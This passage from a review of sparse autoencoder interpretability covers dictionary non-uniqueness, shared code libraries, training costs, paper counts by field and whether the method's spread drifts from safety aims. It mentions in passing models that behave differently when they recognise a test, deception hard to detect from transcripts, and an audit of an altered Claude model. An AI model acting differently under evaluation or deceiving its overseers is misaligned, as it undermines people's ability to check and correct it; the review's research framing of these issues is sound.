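Ghosh and colleagues also proved that training on less data eventually gives the same features, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) say in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the best solution often isn't unique. They showed that an autoencoder can rebuild activations perfectly without recovering any true features.

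A small example shows how. Two concepts never occur together, so every activation is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Suppose both features respond to both concepts, giving the codes (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). A decoder with the columns (4/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, 4/3) rebuilds both activations exactly:

1 × (4/3, −2/3) + 0.5 × (−2/3, 4/3) = (1, 0)

0.5 × (4/3, −2/3) + 1 × (−2/3, 4/3) = (0, 1)

Explained variance is 100%, but neither feature represents a single concept. An L1 penalty would favour the correct dictionary, because its codes are smaller when all columns have length one. A TopK rule that allows two active features would not favour the correct dictionary, which may partly explain why TopK varies more between runs.

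Tang and colleagues propose fixing some features to known directions. This improved recovery in their tests, but researchers can do it only for concepts they already know.

### Searching for each code

The Archetypal SAE makes dictionaries more stable by limiting where their directions can lie. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead removed the encoder and used classic dictionary learning, which searches for each input's code separately. The search minimizes the same squared error and L1 penalty as the original sparse autoencoders.

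In the earlier example with three directions, the encoder halved the strengths of two overlapping concepts, but a search could recover the correct strengths. Choi and colleagues suspect that such errors push the dictionary toward different results in different runs. After each search, their method recalculates the active strengths without the penalty, to undo shrinkage, and then updates the dictionary. It also discourages features that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

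The method recovered the true features almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings. These were easier than Korznikov and colleagues' data in one respect, because 60 active features in 768 dimensions interfere with each other less than 20 active features in 100 dimensions. If each feature is detected using its own direction, the typical interference is √(60/768), or 0.28, compared with √(20/100), or 0.45. About 40 absent features in Korznikov and colleagues' data would then look at least as strong as a typical real one, compared with fewer than one in the smallest of the new settings.

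On four real image and language models, the new method's feature directions agreed 17.6% better between runs than the average for six autoencoder designs, and its feature strengths agreed 35.9% better. Compared with the best design on each measure, the gains were 1.9% and 13.3%. Probing results were about the same as before. The method is slower, and the group tested it only on fairly small models.

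In the artificial tests, dictionaries that agreed more between runs tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.90. Agreement does not prove accuracy, however, since principal component analysis gives the same components every time whether or not they match real concepts. A search may also recover information the model itself cannot use, a concern Bricken and colleagues raised earlier.

### A task where learned features clearly win

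Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, give the strongest opposing evidence. They matched corresponding terms in different systems, such as the same body part in catalogues of mouse and human anatomy. Using Gemma 2 9B and a public dictionary of 131,072 features, they compared the features active on each term and gave rare features more weight, as in *Latent Terms*. Their control was a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, with the same weighting.

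Each score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect score is 1. Lean and HOL Light are languages for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

| Task | Random, weighted | Learned, unweighted | Learned, weighted | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease terms | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.817 | 0.701 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.886 | 0.812 |
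| Chinese to English terms | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 | 0.650 |
| Lean to HOL Light | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 | 0.539 |

With features weighted by rarity, the learned dictionary beat the random one on every task. Without the weighting, a few features dominated, including one for mathematical or programming notation that was active on 99% of ordinary text. The effect of weighting helps explain why other tests might miss a real difference between learned and random features.

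This result is more compatible with the findings of Korznikov and colleagues than it seems. The matching task uses only the encoder, and in their tests, too, a frozen encoder did consistently worse than a trained one. The task also combines many features, so success does not prove that each has the right name. Simpler methods came close to the features on the biomedical tasks. Comparing the spelling of disease terms scored 0.779, and raw activations with their most common direction removed scored 0.864 on anatomy. With Llama 3.1 8B, activations corrected in this way beat the features on anatomy, 0.871 to 0.844.

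### A protocol for other fields

These results suggest five checks for a scientist who wants to report that a feature represents something:

1. Hold out labels before starting. Use one part of the data to train the autoencoder, another to choose and name features, and a third to test them. Keep scans from the same patient, or closely related proteins, in the same part.
2. Repeat the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the model. High explained variance is not enough, since autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of an untrained medical image model well.
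3. Repeat it with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, preferably one with a frozen encoder, and let it search the same labels. Compare both scores with what guessing would achieve, and report each test separately.
4. Train at least five autoencoders with different starting weights and report how often the feature returns. A feature that appears in only half of all runs has about a 6% chance of turning up in all four of the others.
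5. Train a linear probe on the same labels. If it does better, use it for prediction and keep the autoencoder for finding things that nobody has labelled.

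## The shared code that carried the method between fields

Several groups give away code for training sparse autoencoders, so researchers can apply the method to a new kind of model without writing their own code from scratch. Much of this code began in AI safety research. Fields that adopted it also adopted many of its settings and measures of success, some of which don't suit proteins or images.

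### Libraries for language models

To apply the method, researchers collect activations, train the autoencoder and work out what the features mean. Training is much the same for every kind of model, so a library written for one field can often be used in another. The other two steps depend on the model and the subject.

Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin created Decode Research's *SAELens* in 2024. Its stated aims, like those of an early release, *SAE Lens*, include "insights which make it easier to create safe and aligned AI systems". The library works most closely with TransformerLens, a tool for inspecting language models. For other models built with PyTorch, the usual software for neural networks, users can apply its autoencoders to activations they collect themselves. Users of the library can also download trained autoencoders, including those in Gemma Scope.

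Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller had released the dictionary_learning library and trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M by early 2024. SourcePulse's entry on the library lists five autoencoder designs, each with its own training routine. The library's tests measure how well an autoencoder rebuilds activations and how the rebuilt activations affect a language model's predictions, so users must largely work out for themselves what the features represent.

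EleutherAI's *sparsify* (2024) trains TopK autoencoders and transcoders on language models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. It computes activations during training instead of storing them, which saves disk space but makes it slower to try several settings on the same data.

### Two routes into vision

Sonia Joseph developed Prisma, a toolkit for vision transformers, at the Mila institute in Montreal and in the community around MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. She announced it in March 2024 in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, written with Neel Nanda. Prisma gives researchers access to the activations inside an image model, which is the first step, and can also train autoencoders.

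*Overcomplete*, which has support from Harvard's Kempner Institute, trains on a table of activations, one per row, that the user has to prepare. It also includes older methods such as SemiNMF, which makes comparisons easier. Thomas Fel co-wrote all three papers listed on its page, including those on archetypal and universal autoencoders.

Samuel Stevens of Ohio State University wrote a third vision library, saev, for his group's 2025 study of CLIP and DINOv2. *Package saev*, the OSU NLP Group's guide to the library, divides the work into six steps. The software collects activations, trains autoencoders and displays features. It leaves users to propose what the features mean and to build datasets to test those proposals, though the package includes some code for that.

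The library descends from code written for language models. OSU NLP Group's *saev* began as a fork, a copy developed separately from the original, of code by Hugo Fry. Fry had forked his from Joseph Bloom, the first author of SAELens. Fry's *Towards Multimodal Interpretability* described training an autoencoder on CLIP with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The code was in a repository named "mats_sae_training_for_ViTs" (ViTs are vision transformers). Stevens later co-wrote the studies of fish, butterflies and insects, so the work that began with Bloom's code had reached biology within about two years.

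Pach's group, which devised the monosemanticity score, copied the whole of dictionary_learning, including its licence, into the repository for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* and credited the source. The copy still contains a test of how well a language model predicts text after a sparse autoencoder has rebuilt its activations. That test can't be used on CLIP's image encoder, which doesn't predict text, so the group needed its own measure.

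### From language models to nanobodies

Simon and Zou based their protein autoencoders on a design from earlier language-model research. They thanked Alex Tamkin and Nicholas Joseph, who had both co-written *Towards Monosemanticity*, for helpful discussions, so the method probably spread through personal contact as well as papers. They do not name a library as the source of their autoencoder code. The code is laid out like dictionary_learning, with one file of designs and a folder of training routines, but this is weak evidence of copying.

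Most of the code Simon and Zou added was for working with proteins. It extracts activations from ESM-2, turns Swiss-Prot annotations into a label for each amino acid, matches features to those labels and displays the results. They published it in November 2024 as the InterPLM toolkit. They warned users of an early version that its short example would produce 2,560 features, of which only three matched a concept. All three matched coiled coils, in which helices wind around one another.

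The toolkit has since grown to support four autoencoder designs and includes trained autoencoders for two sizes of ESM-2. Simon and Zou's instructions explain that a user can study a different protein model by writing an adapter to extract its activations, without changing the rest of the code. A bachelor's student did this for ProGen2, a model that generates proteins, and published the result as *progen2_large_L24_SAE_k10*.

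In their 2026 nanobody study, Murakami and colleagues wrote that they used "the same architecture as Simon and Zou". They kept the ratio of 32 features to each number in the activation, which gave them 10,240 features for an activation of 320 numbers. About 1% of the features, or roughly 100, were active at a time. Simon and Zou had chosen 10,240 features for 5 million varied proteins, while the nanobody group trained on 100,000 sequences that share one basic shape. The smaller and more uniform dataset may not need as many features.

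Companies have begun to supply similar tools. EvolutionaryScale provides autoencoder software for its protein model, ESM C. NVIDIA's *Sparse Autoencoders for Model Interpretability* is a general library with separate instructions for particular models. NVIDIA has used it to build a public display of features from CodonFM, a biological model.

### Why it costs little to start

Training an autoencoder requires no labels and no changes to the model. Once researchers have run the model over their data and stored the activations, they can train as many autoencoders on them as they like.

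Storage can be the larger problem. In his guide to saev, Stevens calculates that storing one layer's output from a medium-sized vision transformer on ImageNet takes about 723 gigabytes (1.2 million pictures, 196 patches per picture, 768 numbers per patch and four bytes per number). Storing only each picture's summary vector would take 3.7 gigabytes. Reading the full set from disk is slower than the training itself, so saev can train several autoencoders at once on each batch it loads.

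Christopher Potts, the *AxBench* co-author, has estimated that training the autoencoders for a much larger project, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, cost $210,000 to $350,000. DeepMind said the training took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, or about 6.3 × 10²² operations. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, this takes 175,000 hours on one processor, priced at $1.20 to $2.00 per hour. The estimate excludes the cost of running Gemma and storing 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is about a million gigabytes).

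The same arithmetic gives tiny figures for many scientific models. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each activation. Simon and Zou's autoencoders had about 6.6 million weights, and each saw about a billion activations:

6 × 6.6 million × 1.02 billion ≈ 4 × 10¹⁶ operations

At Potts's assumed speed, training one autoencoder would take about seven minutes, and training all 120 ESM-2 autoencoders would take about 13 hours and cost under $30. Small autoencoders use processors less efficiently, so the true cost was probably several times higher, but still far below Gemma Scope's.

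Kendiukhov's Geneformer atlas used one million positions per layer. The activations for each layer take up 4.6 gigabytes, and a single training pass over them would take less than a second at the same speed. This small scale explains why one researcher can produce an atlas of a biological model. Gemma Scope is not directly comparable, because DeepMind was building a public collection of autoencoders for every layer of much larger models.

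Some projects take longer. A reader who tried to repeat Fry's experiment on CLIP expected training to take about a week. Using less data saves money, but Ghosh and colleagues found that language-model autoencoders trained on much less data learned mostly different features. Kendiukhov's million positions per layer may also be too few for stable features, though a cell model may not need as much data as a language model.

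Newcomers also need less expertise than before. Stevens suggests pasting a text version of the saev documentation into a chatbot and asking it questions. Nous Research's *SAELens* is a set of installable instructions that AI agents can follow to operate the library.

### Settings that came with the code

Many users start from the settings in an example. The AI Safety Foundation's *Sparse Autoencoder*, an early library, follows *Towards Monosemanticity* by default. The table shows how much settings vary among some projects outside language.

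| Project | Features per number in the activation | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|
| InterPLM, original study | 32 | L1 penalty of 0.07 to 0.2 |
| InterPLM, current example | 4 | L1 penalty of 0.06 |
| Nanobody study | 32 | L1 penalty of 0.07 |
| ProGen2 thesis | 4 | BatchTopK, 10 active |
| Pach's study of CLIP | 1 to 64 | BatchTopK, 20 active |
| Geneformer atlas | 4 | TopK |

An L1 penalty does not carry over well from one model to another. If every activation doubles in size, the squared error grows fourfold but the L1 norm only doubles, so the same penalty has half as much influence. The nanobody group retuned its penalty to 0.07, the lowest value Simon and Zou had tried. A TopK limit is easier to reuse because it allows the same number of active features at any scale.

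Rescaling all activations to a standard size would reduce the problem with L1, and papers from Anthropic and OpenAI recommend it. Stevens advised saev users against it because his code for it had a bug, so anyone who followed his advice departed from the recommended training method for a reason unrelated to images.

### A measure that hid a failure

InterPLM also includes a measure called loss recovered, which compares the model's prediction loss under three conditions:

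loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE)/(L_zero − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the unchanged model, L_SAE is the loss when the autoencoder's rebuilt activations replace the originals, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace them. A perfect autoencoder scores 100%, and one that does no better than zeros scores 0%. One that does worse than zeros should score below 0%, but the InterPLM code reports any negative result as 0%.

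The student who studied ProGen2 ran into this limit. An autoencoder with 10 active features per amino acid scored 0%, so the true score could have been zero or negative. Its prediction loss was 2.99, about the same as assigning equal probability to all 20 amino acids (ln 20, or 3.00). Another autoencoder, with 350 active features, scored 95.6%, with a loss of 2.52.

Yet the autoencoder with 10 active features matched 28.3% of 734 biological concepts, while the one with 350 matched 14.6%. The student concluded that greater sparsity had made the features easier to interpret but reduced accuracy. InterPLM's lenient scoring of long domains may also have helped, because it favours features that are active at a few very reliable positions. Protein researchers who reported only matched concepts would have chosen the autoencoder with 10 active features, even though it had lost nearly everything ProGen2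 needs to make predictions.

### Feature dashboards

Bricken and colleagues published a website for browsing their features in October 2023, and such dashboards have since become common. Fry built one for CLIP, and *InterProt*, the toolkit from Adams and colleagues, has one for proteins. InterPLM's dashboard lets biologists examine thousands of features without writing code. It shows where a feature is active along a protein's sequence and on its folded structure, how many proteins activate it and which Swiss-Prot concepts it matches.

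The software selects which examples of a feature people see. For each feature, saev collects pictures from the 128 patches that activate it most strongly, and Stevens recommends looking at features that activate strongly but rarely. InterPLM also saves proteins that activate a feature more weakly, which gives a fairer view of how specific the feature is.

A dashboard cannot show whether the model learned a feature. For example, the single-amino-acid features from the shuffled version of ESM-2 would look convincing on any dashboard.

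### Controls and usage

Simon and Zou ran that shuffled-weight control for their paper, but their step-by-step instructions for InterPLM do not include it, and neither do the guide to saev or the list of tutorials for SAELens. SAELens offers tutorials on artificial data, where users know the true features, and Overcomplete provides older methods for comparison. For language models, researchers can also use a separate set of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues introduced in *SAEBench* (2025). Three of the four creators of SAELens helped write that paper.

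Adding random controls would take little programming. Simon and Zou tested single neurons by building an autoencoder that passes each neuron through unchanged, so the rest of their code could treat neurons as features. A user could run a random dictionary through the same code. Repeating the analysis on a shuffled model requires new activations and new training, but for a small protein model this takes very little compute. If the standard examples included both checks, many newcomers would probably run them.

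Public figures give only a rough idea of how many people use these libraries. On GitHub, sparsify had 414 stars in January 2025. SourcePulse lists 322 stars for dictionary_learning, and ecosyste.ms lists 71 stars and 676 downloads in a month for *overcomplete*, but neither page dates its figures, so the counts may come from different times. Users can star a project to bookmark it without ever using the code, and automated systems and repeat installations can inflate download counts. The figures also leave out much of the spread between fields. For example, Pach's group copied dictionary_learning into their own repository, and people who download that copy aren't counted in the original's figures.

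## Counting papers by field, 2024 to 2026

Nobody appears to have published a count of sparse autoencoder papers by field. Existing counts cover mechanistic interpretability (the wider study of how neural networks compute their outputs) and sparse autoencoders in language research. They show that interest grew quickly from 2023, but not how much of the growth was in biology, medicine or physics.

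### Counts of interpretability research

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked topics in 80,814 papers that five large AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. They used software to extract keywords from the papers' titles and author-supplied keyword lists, then merged different wordings of the same topic. They found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The topic appeared at three of the five conferences.

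The number of papers grew 3.7-fold in the last year, but the conferences also accepted more papers of every kind, 19,800 in 2025 compared with 14,399 in 2024. The topic's share of all papers therefore grew less:

(100/19,800) / (27/14,399) ≈ 2.7

From 2023 to 2025, the number of papers grew 7.7-fold and their share grew 4.7-fold. These figures can't show how researchers reacted to Google DeepMind's negative results in March 2025, because NeurIPS was the only one of the five conferences that accepted submissions for its 2025 meeting after that month.

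Khanbayov and Kurban think papers on sparse autoencoders could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027. They treat fast growth in a new topic that appears at several conferences as an early warning of a surge, and sparse autoencoders fit this pattern. Only 19 of the 71 topics that fit the pattern in the 2022 data had at least tripled by 2025. "Interpretability" grew 4.4-fold but didn't fit the pattern because the word was too old to count as new. "Sparse autoencoder" is also an old term, so the same rule might exclude it.

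Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched databases that cover many more publications. In Web of Science, "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 papers from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The much broader term "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 934, 1,274 and 1,963 for the same years. Their Scopus search, which included preprints, also showed notable growth since 2020, but they give those figures only as a chart.

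The Web of Science counts are incomplete, since Khanbayov and Kurban found more papers from 2024 at AI conferences alone. They are also hard to reproduce. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that a search for the phrase returned 24 papers on 17 April 2025, but their yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 35. The database may have added papers between the two searches.

### A count for language research

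The closest thing to a count of sparse autoencoder papers is a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (natural language processing). They collected 199 records up to 12 October 2026, merged five pairs that overlapped or were versions of the same paper, checked each remaining record and kept 138 studies. The table shows yearly totals summed from their figures, alongside the other counts.

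| What was counted | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability, AI conferences | – | 13 | 27 | 100 | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability, Web of Science | 3 | 9 | 23 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoders in language research | – | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that their figures do not show how fast publication grew. They looked mainly for papers from 2024 onward and date each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts as a 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues' paper, for example, appeared in 2023 but is dated 2024 in the survey.

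The survey is more useful for seeing the studies' topics. The largest group was research on the method itself, with 33 studies mainly about features and 28 about dictionary design. Safety and alignment was the main topic of 17 studies, or 12%. That share changed little, from 2 of 18 studies in 2024 to 6 of 53 in 2025 and 9 of 66 in 2026. Studies of speech, or of models that combine text with images or sound, rose from 1 in 2025 to 11 in 2026. The survey included these studies only if they were relevant to language, so the counts don't show how much research there was on image models.

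### Why keyword searches go wrong

A search for "sparse autoencoder" returns many papers unrelated to interpreting models, because engineers have long used the term for networks that extract patterns from raw data for a classifier. For example, *SOSAE* (2025), a paper on a new autoencoder design, cites a 2018 study on detecting intruders on computer networks and a 2020 study on recognising Parkinson's disease from voice recordings.

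Looser searches return even more unrelated papers. A search for "sparse" and "autoencoders" as separate words would find "Embarrassingly shallow autoencoders for sparse data", a recommender-system paper that Vančura and colleagues cite. Its data is sparse because most people have chosen only a few of the available items. A search for "SAE" has the same problem, since doctors use the abbreviation for a serious adverse event in a drug trial.

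A title search would also miss some of the most important papers. The full title of *Towards Monosemanticity* includes "dictionary learning" but not "sparse autoencoders", and the full title of *Scaling Monosemanticity* includes neither. The title of the paper by Choi and colleagues includes the abbreviation and "sparse coding", but not the full term. Searching abstracts as well would find more of these papers, but also more unrelated ones.

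Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for "mechanistic interpretability" in PubMed, a database of medical research, but most results concerned mechanisms in the body. One paper, for example, combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of glioblastoma, a brain tumour. They left PubMed out of their analysis because they would have had to check its results by hand. Their search of Web of Science returned accurate results but few of them, partly because researchers published much of this work on blogs and forums that databases don't list. DeepMind also published its negative results in a blog post, so a database that tracks citations between journal articles could easily miss references to them.

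Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in language processing and computer vision, who had often worked separately, increasingly came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Some of the growth in the use of that phrase therefore probably comes from researchers renaming what they already did. For example, many researchers now class probing as mechanistic, though it is older than the label.

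### Which field a paper belongs to

The preprint server arXiv sorts papers into categories that don't correspond well to fields. Researchers can file a study of protein models under machine learning, quantitative biology or both. They may also post it on bioRxiv, a separate server for biology. A count based on arXiv's biology categories would miss biology papers filed only under machine learning, and a count of machine-learning papers would mix studies of proteins with studies of chatbots.

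Some papers still fit several fields after someone has read them. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the embeddings that a search engine uses to find medical texts, so it could count as medicine, language or information retrieval. The studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite include one that compares companies and one that assigns diagnosis codes to medical records. Lamsiyah and colleagues gave each study one main topic but allowed several further labels, and the same approach would work for fields.

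Following the references in a few recent papers is not a reliable way to find all the research in a field, because researchers don't always know what others have done in neighbouring areas. Kendiukhov wrote in his atlas of Geneformer and scGPT that sparse autoencoders "have not been systematically applied to biological foundation models", but Simon and Zou had applied them to every layer of a protein model in 2024. Hu and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used them to adjust physics-based models in this way, although MacMillan and Ouellette had already used them to strengthen a forecast hurricane in GraphCast.

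Even a complete count of sparse autoencoder papers needs to be compared with the total number of papers. If both numbers doubled on arXiv, sparse autoencoder papers would still make up the same share of submissions. Fields grow at different rates, so each field's count needs to be compared with that field's total.

### Four papers and the negative results

A count could also show whether researchers in other fields have noticed the negative results on sparse autoencoders in language models. Signs would include citing those results in new papers and comparing features with a supervised method, such as a linear probe, or with a random control.

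Four papers from 2026 show what such a check involves:

- Wesp and colleagues on medical scans
- Kendiukhov's atlas of single-cell models
- Rosenfeld and Sonnewald on the fluid model Walrus
- Hu and colleagues on the timing of vortices

This is a small sample and not a random one, so it cannot show what is typical of any field.

The citation check covers two of the four papers, those by Wesp and colleagues and by Kendiukhov. Neither cites DeepMind's results on harmful requests, the results of Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks, *AxBench*, or the tests with random weights and random dictionaries. Both cite the papers that established the method, including those by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues. Kendiukhov's most recent reference on sparse autoencoders dates from June 2024, before any of these negative results appeared. Wesp and colleagues cite more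 recent work, including *SAEBench* from 2025, but they had little time to respond to the random dictionary tests, which Korznikov and colleagues posted in February 2026, about a month before Wesp and colleagues posted their paper.

The four papers also differ in the comparisons they make:

| Subject | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|
| Medical scans | Features with the original embeddings in classifying anatomy, and a trained model with an untrained one |
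| Single-cell models | Features with the 50 main axes of variation, and autoencoders trained on different cells |
| Walrus | Correlations with real and time-shuffled enstrophy |
| Vortex timing | Features with principal components and raw activations, and several ways of changing features |

Wesp and colleagues ran both a supervised baseline and a random control. Kendiukhov's atlas has neither, though he shuffled the annotations in his follow-up study. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's shuffling leaves the trained model and its dictionary unchanged, so it is not a random control of this kind. None of Hu and colleagues' six methods used a random dictionary.

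Researchers can use good controls without citing, or even having read, the debate among safety researchers. Wesp and colleagues used an untrained model as a control without citing Heap and colleagues, who had shown why this matters for language models. Simon and Zou had shuffled a protein model's weights even earlier, in 2024. Choi and colleagues, who tested their method on both image and language models, do cite Kantamneni and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues.

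Several other 2026 studies outside language research ran a supervised baseline or a random control, including those by Klotz and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues, and Ahmadov and Mansoury. These studies are listed only because they ran such controls, so adding them to the four could make controls look more common than they are.

### What a proper study would need

A proper study would begin with written rules about which papers to include. A 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, sets such rules for models, methods, dates and types of evidence. The rules cover sparse autoencoders and transcoders, but the listed models are mainly transformers, with related designs allowed where they matter to the method. Anyone using these rules would have to decide separately whether to include studies of U-Nets or of MeshGraphNet, the fluid model that Hu and colleagues used.

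A count across fields would work better if it defined the method and allowed any kind of model. One possible rule is to include a paper if its researchers trained or used a sparse dictionary that reconstructs another network's activations or embeddings. This would exclude the older studies of network intrusion and Parkinson's disease if their autoencoders worked on raw data. It would also exclude Meehan and Pauwels's recommender, which uses TopK but does not reconstruct its input. Transcoders would need a separate rule because they predict a later activation instead of reconstructing the same one.

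The search could use citations of an early study as well as keywords. All four papers in the small check cite Cunningham and colleagues, so a citation search would have found them whatever terms they used. It would also exclude anything published before 2023. Recommender research might need another starting point, such as OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which Vančura and colleagues cite. People would still have to read the results, since many papers cite a method without using it.

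The researchers would then merge the versions of each paper and date it by its first appearance. They could publish their decisions so others can check them, as Lamsiyah and colleagues did with an online register of their studies. Even a complete count would miss companies that use the method without publishing.

Measuring how many papers use controls would require a random sample, but not reading every paper. If one of four randomly chosen papers used a control, the true share could be from about 1% to 81%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A sample of about 100 papers would narrow the margin to roughly 10 percentage points either way. Comparing fields would take about 100 papers from each, or every paper in a field that has fewer. Two people should read each paper independently and count a missing citation only if the uncited result appeared several months before the paper.

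## Healthy generalization or drift from safety aims

On one view, sparse autoencoders are a general method that has spread to problems it suits. On another, research meant to make AI safer is losing people and attention to work that is easier to publish, while other fields adopt a tool that its developers have begun to doubt. Both could be true, because the method can suit these new problems even if safety research is losing people to them.

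### The case for generalization

*Position*, by Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues, starts from autoencoders' poor results on language models. In those tests, researchers chose a concept in advance and used the autoencoder to detect it, steer towards it or remove it. In the successful uses, they used the autoencoder to find the concept. For example, someone asks what makes people click on a headline, and the autoencoder supplies candidates. Peng and colleagues call such concepts "unknown", although they may be familiar. A researcher can know what surprise is without knowing that it attracts clicks.

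One of their two main examples is a method for generating hypotheses from text. Researchers train an autoencoder on embeddings of headlines, select the features that best predict clicks and have a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including topic models and prompting a language model, and people rated the hypotheses as more helpful. Movva also led that study, so the example is not independent of the argument. The other example is a study of a language model writing a couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended with that word, which suggested it had planned the rhyme.

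Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable features are acceptable for discovery because researchers can check the result without them. Suppose a feature responds to only half of the headlines about protests. A researcher who suspects that protests attract clicks can test the idea by labeling every headline directly, so the feature's misses don't affect the test. A monitoring system that relied on the same feature would miss half of the headlines it was meant to detect.

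The uses that Peng and colleagues suggest for the method include safety work, such as finding out what undesirable behaviours language models have. Safety and biology differ more in how easily people can check a discovery than in whether the method suits them. Anyone can label headlines about protests, and a biologist can test a mutation in a laboratory, but nobody can reliably tell from a transcript whether a model meant to deceive.

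The distinction between known and unknown concepts also doesn't explain every negative result. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in the audit of the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, which was a search for an unknown cause. Peng and colleagues discuss another objection, that the most important problems may involve known concepts. Someone who believes this could accept their whole argument and still see little reason to invest more in sparse autoencoders.

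A simpler argument for generalization is that sparse coding came from neuroscience and signal processing, and nobody used it for AI safety for more than 20 years. Safety was therefore not the method's original purpose, although it was a purpose of the people who later adapted it. They also hoped to learn from models as well as control them, as Elhage and colleagues' interest in AlphaFold shows. Barez and colleagues list scientific curiosity and discovery alongside safety among the reasons to study a model's internals.

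Some researchers in other fields make much the same argument. Beattie and colleagues cite *Position* to support using features to look for traits that nobody has catalogued. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structures, acknowledges that autoencoders tend to do worse than linear probes but still uses them for discovery. So at least some adopters know the method's weaknesses and have a reason to use it despite them.

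The most enthusiastic case comes from a company, Goodfire, whose *On Optimism for Interpretability* predicts that extracting insights from superhuman models will become one of the main ways people do science. It also argues that science can improve the method. Scientific models usually learn from measurements of the physical world, so researchers can check the models' features against known facts, which is harder with a language model. Latent Space's summary of its interview with two Goodfire employees says that the same tools carry over cleanly from language models to genomics and medical imaging.

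Goodfire has a commercial interest in presenting many fields as promising, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. It published its Alzheimer's result on 28 January 2026 and announced a new round of investment eight days later. Its research list also includes a project with the company Rakuten that uses autoencoder features to detect personal information.

### The case for drift

One version of the drift argument, that other fields are importing a method its developers found weak, fits some adopters better than others. Researchers began applying autoencoders to images and proteins in 2024, before the main negative results. Those results also mostly concern tasks where people have labels or already know the concept. They therefore apply to using features to classify scans that doctors have already labelled, but may not apply to looking for traits that nobody has labelled. Adoption is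 more worrying when adopters seem unaware of the problem. Two of the 2026 papers discussed earlier, on medical scans and single-cell models, cited none of the main negative results.

A second version concerns people and attention. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its strategy, it also argued that an additional researcher would probably do more good working on safety-relevant "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems in today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. For example, researchers can try to stop a current model from behaving differently when it recognises a test, because they will need to do the same with more capable models. Finding binding sites in a protein model would not count as a proxy task of this kind.

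But the team addressed this advice to researchers who share its goals. It mainly wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence to go well, and it wants its work to produce results within about ten years, with extra weight on the next two to five. A biologist who wants to understand proteins is not failing by this standard. The advice matters more for a safety researcher who moves to biology hoping the work will eventually help safety. In the team's view, that researcher should be able to explain how it will help and find a task that shows progress.

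Barez and colleagues describe a related risk they call opportunity cost. Interpretability research uses skilled people and a lot of computing power. If these resources could have strengthened safeguards or safety training sooner, devoting too much of them to interpretability would leave AI systems less safe overall. They say that before making large investments, funders should estimate how much each project would improve safety compared with other uses of the money.

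Barez and colleagues are comparing interpretability with other safety work, not safety with biology. Their argument still applies to biology, since research on proteins usually offers a less direct safety benefit than research on language models. But they also say that the field's assumption that understanding models makes them safer is largely untested. This weakens the case that researchers who move to other fields are drifting from safety aims, because nobody can tell how much safety benefit is lost without knowing how much the original research was producing.

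### The method can move without the people

The spread of sparse autoencoders to other fields harms safety research only if it diverts people, money or computing power that would otherwise have gone to safety work. A butterfly researcher who trains one is unlikely to divert any of these, because the code is free to copy and the researcher would probably have studied butterflies anyway.

There is very little evidence about whether this drift has happened. A few careers can be traced through the papers, and they point in different directions. Hugo Fry went from studying vision transformers to generating chest X-ray reports. Subhash Kantamneni co-wrote the study of 113 classification tasks and then worked on natural language autoencoders, which researchers have used to audit language models. Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Both Kantamneni and the DeepMind team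 moved away from sparse autoencoders but kept working on safety, which is the opposite of what the drift argument predicts.

These are well-known researchers and may not be typical. The available paper counts are also inconclusive. Safety's share of sparse autoencoder studies in language research changed little between 2024 and 2026, but that count leaves out anyone who moved to another field.

Interpretability is a small enough field for a few departures to matter. Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on it full time. If 15 of them moved to biology, the field would lose more than a tenth of its full-time researchers. But Goodfire uses this guess to argue for more investment and does not explain how it reached it. New users of sparse autoencoders may make up for some departures if they improve the method in ways that help safety researchers.

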